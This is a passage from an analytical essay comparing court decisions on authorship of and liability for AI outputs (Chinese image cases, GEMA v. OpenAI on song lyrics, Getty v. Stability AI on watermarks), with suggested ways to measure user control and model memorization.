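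The tool also affects how easily users can show what each of their choices did. Stable Diffusion lets them fix the seed, so they can usually recreate a picture and then change one setting at a time. However, this doesn't show that they could foresee the result. The Office's reasoning gives more weight to that kind of control, while the Beijing court's gives more weight to the user's influence on the picture.

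Chinese courts have since protected some generated pictures and refused to protect others. A court in Changshu protected a Midjourney picture of a heart-shaped balloon that its creator had refined with further prompts and edited in Photoshop. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs, partly because the claimant couldn't provide records of how the pictures were made. The Beijing Internet Court also refused to protect a picture of a cat pendant that year. The claimant had recreated the process after the dispute began, and the court didn't accept this as evidence of the original choices.

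These cases make the log important, which it is not in the American debate about principles. If two users in China do the same work, one who saved every prompt, setting and intermediate picture may be able to prove authorship when one who saved nothing cannot. Allen would have a similar problem there as long as he kept his prompts secret.

### Song lyrics in Munich

In liability cases, the user and the provider would usually both prefer not to be responsible for the output. In GEMA v. OpenAI, the German music rights society GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in large part. A regional court in Munich largely ruled for GEMA in November 2025. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), covers two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

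GEMA's lawyers had asked short questions, such as what the lyrics, chorus or first verse of a named song were. They ran some tests on the ordinary chatbot and others on custom versions they had built, which had web search turned off and were told to act as experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full.

OpenAI argued that the user was responsible because the user makes the output by entering a prompt (PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) covers the ruling). It told the court that the user's input is always decisive and that the operator doesn't know in advance what the model will generate. It also accused GEMA of provoking the outputs by trying the prompts several times and assigning the expert role.

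To show that a user can provoke lyrics, OpenAI wrote a riddle with 13 tasks, each with a one-word answer. One task was to give another word for "without breath", and another was to multiply 6 by 6. Joined together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court accepted that users can provoke an output in this way, but found that GEMA's simple questions were not comparable.

The adversarial compression ratio makes the same distinction. OpenAI's riddle is more than ten times as long as the 13 words it produces, so the prompt could have supplied nearly all the information about those words. A question that names only the song is far shorter than the lyrics, so it can't have supplied their words. The court reached this conclusion by reading the prompts, and calculating the ratio would only have confirmed it.

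The court held that OpenAI had control over the infringing act (*Tatherrschaft*) because it had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them, and was responsible for the models' design and for what they had memorized. According to an official database's summary of the judgment, this control can pass to a user who provokes an output, but simple prompts don't transfer it.

Steerability tests measure a different kind of control. Someone who asks for a song's lyrics by name and reliably gets them would do very well on such a test, but the court didn't hold users like this responsible for the copy. It gave more weight to control over how the lyrics got into the model, which the user doesn't have.

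The two sides also disputed who was responsible for the randomness in the outputs. OpenAI argued that inconsistent outputs showed that the lyrics were not stored in its models. GEMA replied that the models always produce the same probabilities for the same input, and that OpenAI adds randomness through how it chooses to turn those probabilities into text. GEMA also said that memorized words often have a probability close to 100 percent, so the randomness mostly affects the introductory and closing remarks. A researcher could test this by calculating each token's probability and checking whether the lyrics have higher probabilities than the text around them.

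Several outputs mixed real lyrics with invented ones. For the song "36 Grad", ChatGPT reproduced the 25-word chorus correctly and then made up a verse. The court held that the correct chorus was enough for infringement. An average similarity score for the whole answer could have hidden the copied chorus.

The court also considered what OpenAI knew and could have done. It found the company at least negligent on the claim about copies inside the models, because a researcher working for OpenAI had helped write a study, published in 2021, of memorization in one of its earlier models. OpenAI also kept using the lyrics for a year after GEMA's warning letter, although by its own estimate it could have trained a new model in six months. These findings concern OpenAI's knowledge and its power to prevent harm, and no causal share measures either.

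OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The appeal was still open at the end of July 2026, when *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported that the lower court had also largely ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno. That ruling, about six songs including "Mambo No. 5", was not final either.

### Watermarks in London

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided Getty Images v. Stability AI. Stable Diffusion had sometimes produced pictures with distorted copies of the watermarks that Getty and its subsidiary iStock put on their photographs. Getty argued that this infringed its trademarks. Stability replied that users, through their prompts, were responsible for what the model generated.

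The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected Stability's argument. Stability had trained the model and made it available, and unlike the user, it could have removed watermarked photographs from the training data. But she found infringement only for some pictures from early versions of the model and described it as extremely limited. On copyright, she held that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy because it didn't store the photographs. The Munich court later took the opposite view.

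A person who asks for a picture of a temple rarely wants a watermark on it, so the watermark is an uninstructed feature. The Munich users did ask for the lyrics. Both courts held the provider responsible, so in the Munich case, asking for the infringing material was not enough by itself to shift responsibility to the user.

The most useful measurement would be how often the watermarks appear in response to ordinary prompts. Prompts copied from Getty's captions could exaggerate the rate, because the model may have learned to associate those captions with watermarks. A researcher could also retrain the model without the watermarked photographs. If the watermarks then disappeared, this would confirm that the provider's choice of data had caused them.

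### Authorship and liability compared

The four decisions about prompts and outputs ask different questions, so each calls for a different measurement.

| Decision | Question about the user | Useful measurement |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Copyright Office, on Allen | Did the user determine the visible expression? | Which features stay the same when the prompt is rerun, and become rarer with a vaguer prompt |
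| Beijing Internet Court, Li v. Liu | Did the user's creative choices shape the picture? | How much the picture changes with each choice, supported by a log from the time |
| Munich Regional Court, GEMA v. OpenAI | Did the user provoke the output? | How often simple prompts produce the lyrics, with and without special instructions |
| London High Court, Getty v. Stability AI | Who was responsible for the watermark? | How often ordinary prompts produce it, and whether different training data would prevent it |

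In the Munich case, a researcher could test OpenAI's complaint about the expert role by asking the same questions without it. If the chorus appeared in 90 percent of answers with the role and 85 percent without it, the role would hardly matter and the complaint would be weak. If the figure fell to 5 percent without the role, the instruction would explain most of the copying and the complaint would be much stronger. The number of attempts also matters, because even a simple prompt can produce a particular output if someone runs it thousands of times.

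To be the author of an output, a user must have supplied its expression, which a short request rarely does. A user who isn't the author can still be liable, for example for asking for unlawful material in an elaborate way or for deciding to use it afterwards. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the words of a famous song and prints them on shirts for sale. That person isn't the author of the words. The provider may be liable for the chatbot's copy, but the seller can be liable for separately deciding to copy the words onto the shirts.

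Unpredictable outputs also lead to different results for authorship and liability. In a Munich Local Court dispute over whether AI-generated material was protected (AG München, 2026), one party argued that neither users nor developers can predict a specific output in detail. That is a reasonable argument against calling the user an author, and copyright law can leave the output without one. OpenAI used the same unpredictability to argue that it wasn't responsible for the lyrics. If a court accepted both arguments, nobody would own the output or be liable for it. The rights holder would have no remedy, which is a strong reason for courts not to treat unpredictability as a defence for the company that released the model.

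### Numbers in the decisions

None of these decisions rests on a calculated share of the user's control. The 624 in Allen's case is the number of attempts, and the Office regards effort as irrelevant. Applicants must disclaim AI-generated material if there is more than a trivial amount of it, but a brief statement is enough, and the Office says it need not give "the precise proportions of the work" that each tool created.

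The Munich judgment divides only the legal costs by percentage, with OpenAI paying 80 percent and GEMA 20 percent. Under German procedure, this split reflects how far each side won, not how much each contributed to the outputs.

The Munich court came closest to the measures described earlier when it explained how to prove that a model has memorized a text. If the training data are known, researchers can compare them with the model's outputs for simple prompts. Otherwise, the court noted, they can examine the model's certainty using entropy or perplexity (2 raised to the average surprisal per token in bits). Memorized text usually has low perplexity.

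The court didn't need to calculate either one. OpenAI accepted that the lyrics were in its training data, and the judges considered the long matching passages too complex to be a coincidence. The calculation could matter much more if the developer denied having trained on a text, or if the match was short. The court would then need access to the model's probabilities, and would have to check that the text wasn't predictable for some other reason, such as being a common phrase.
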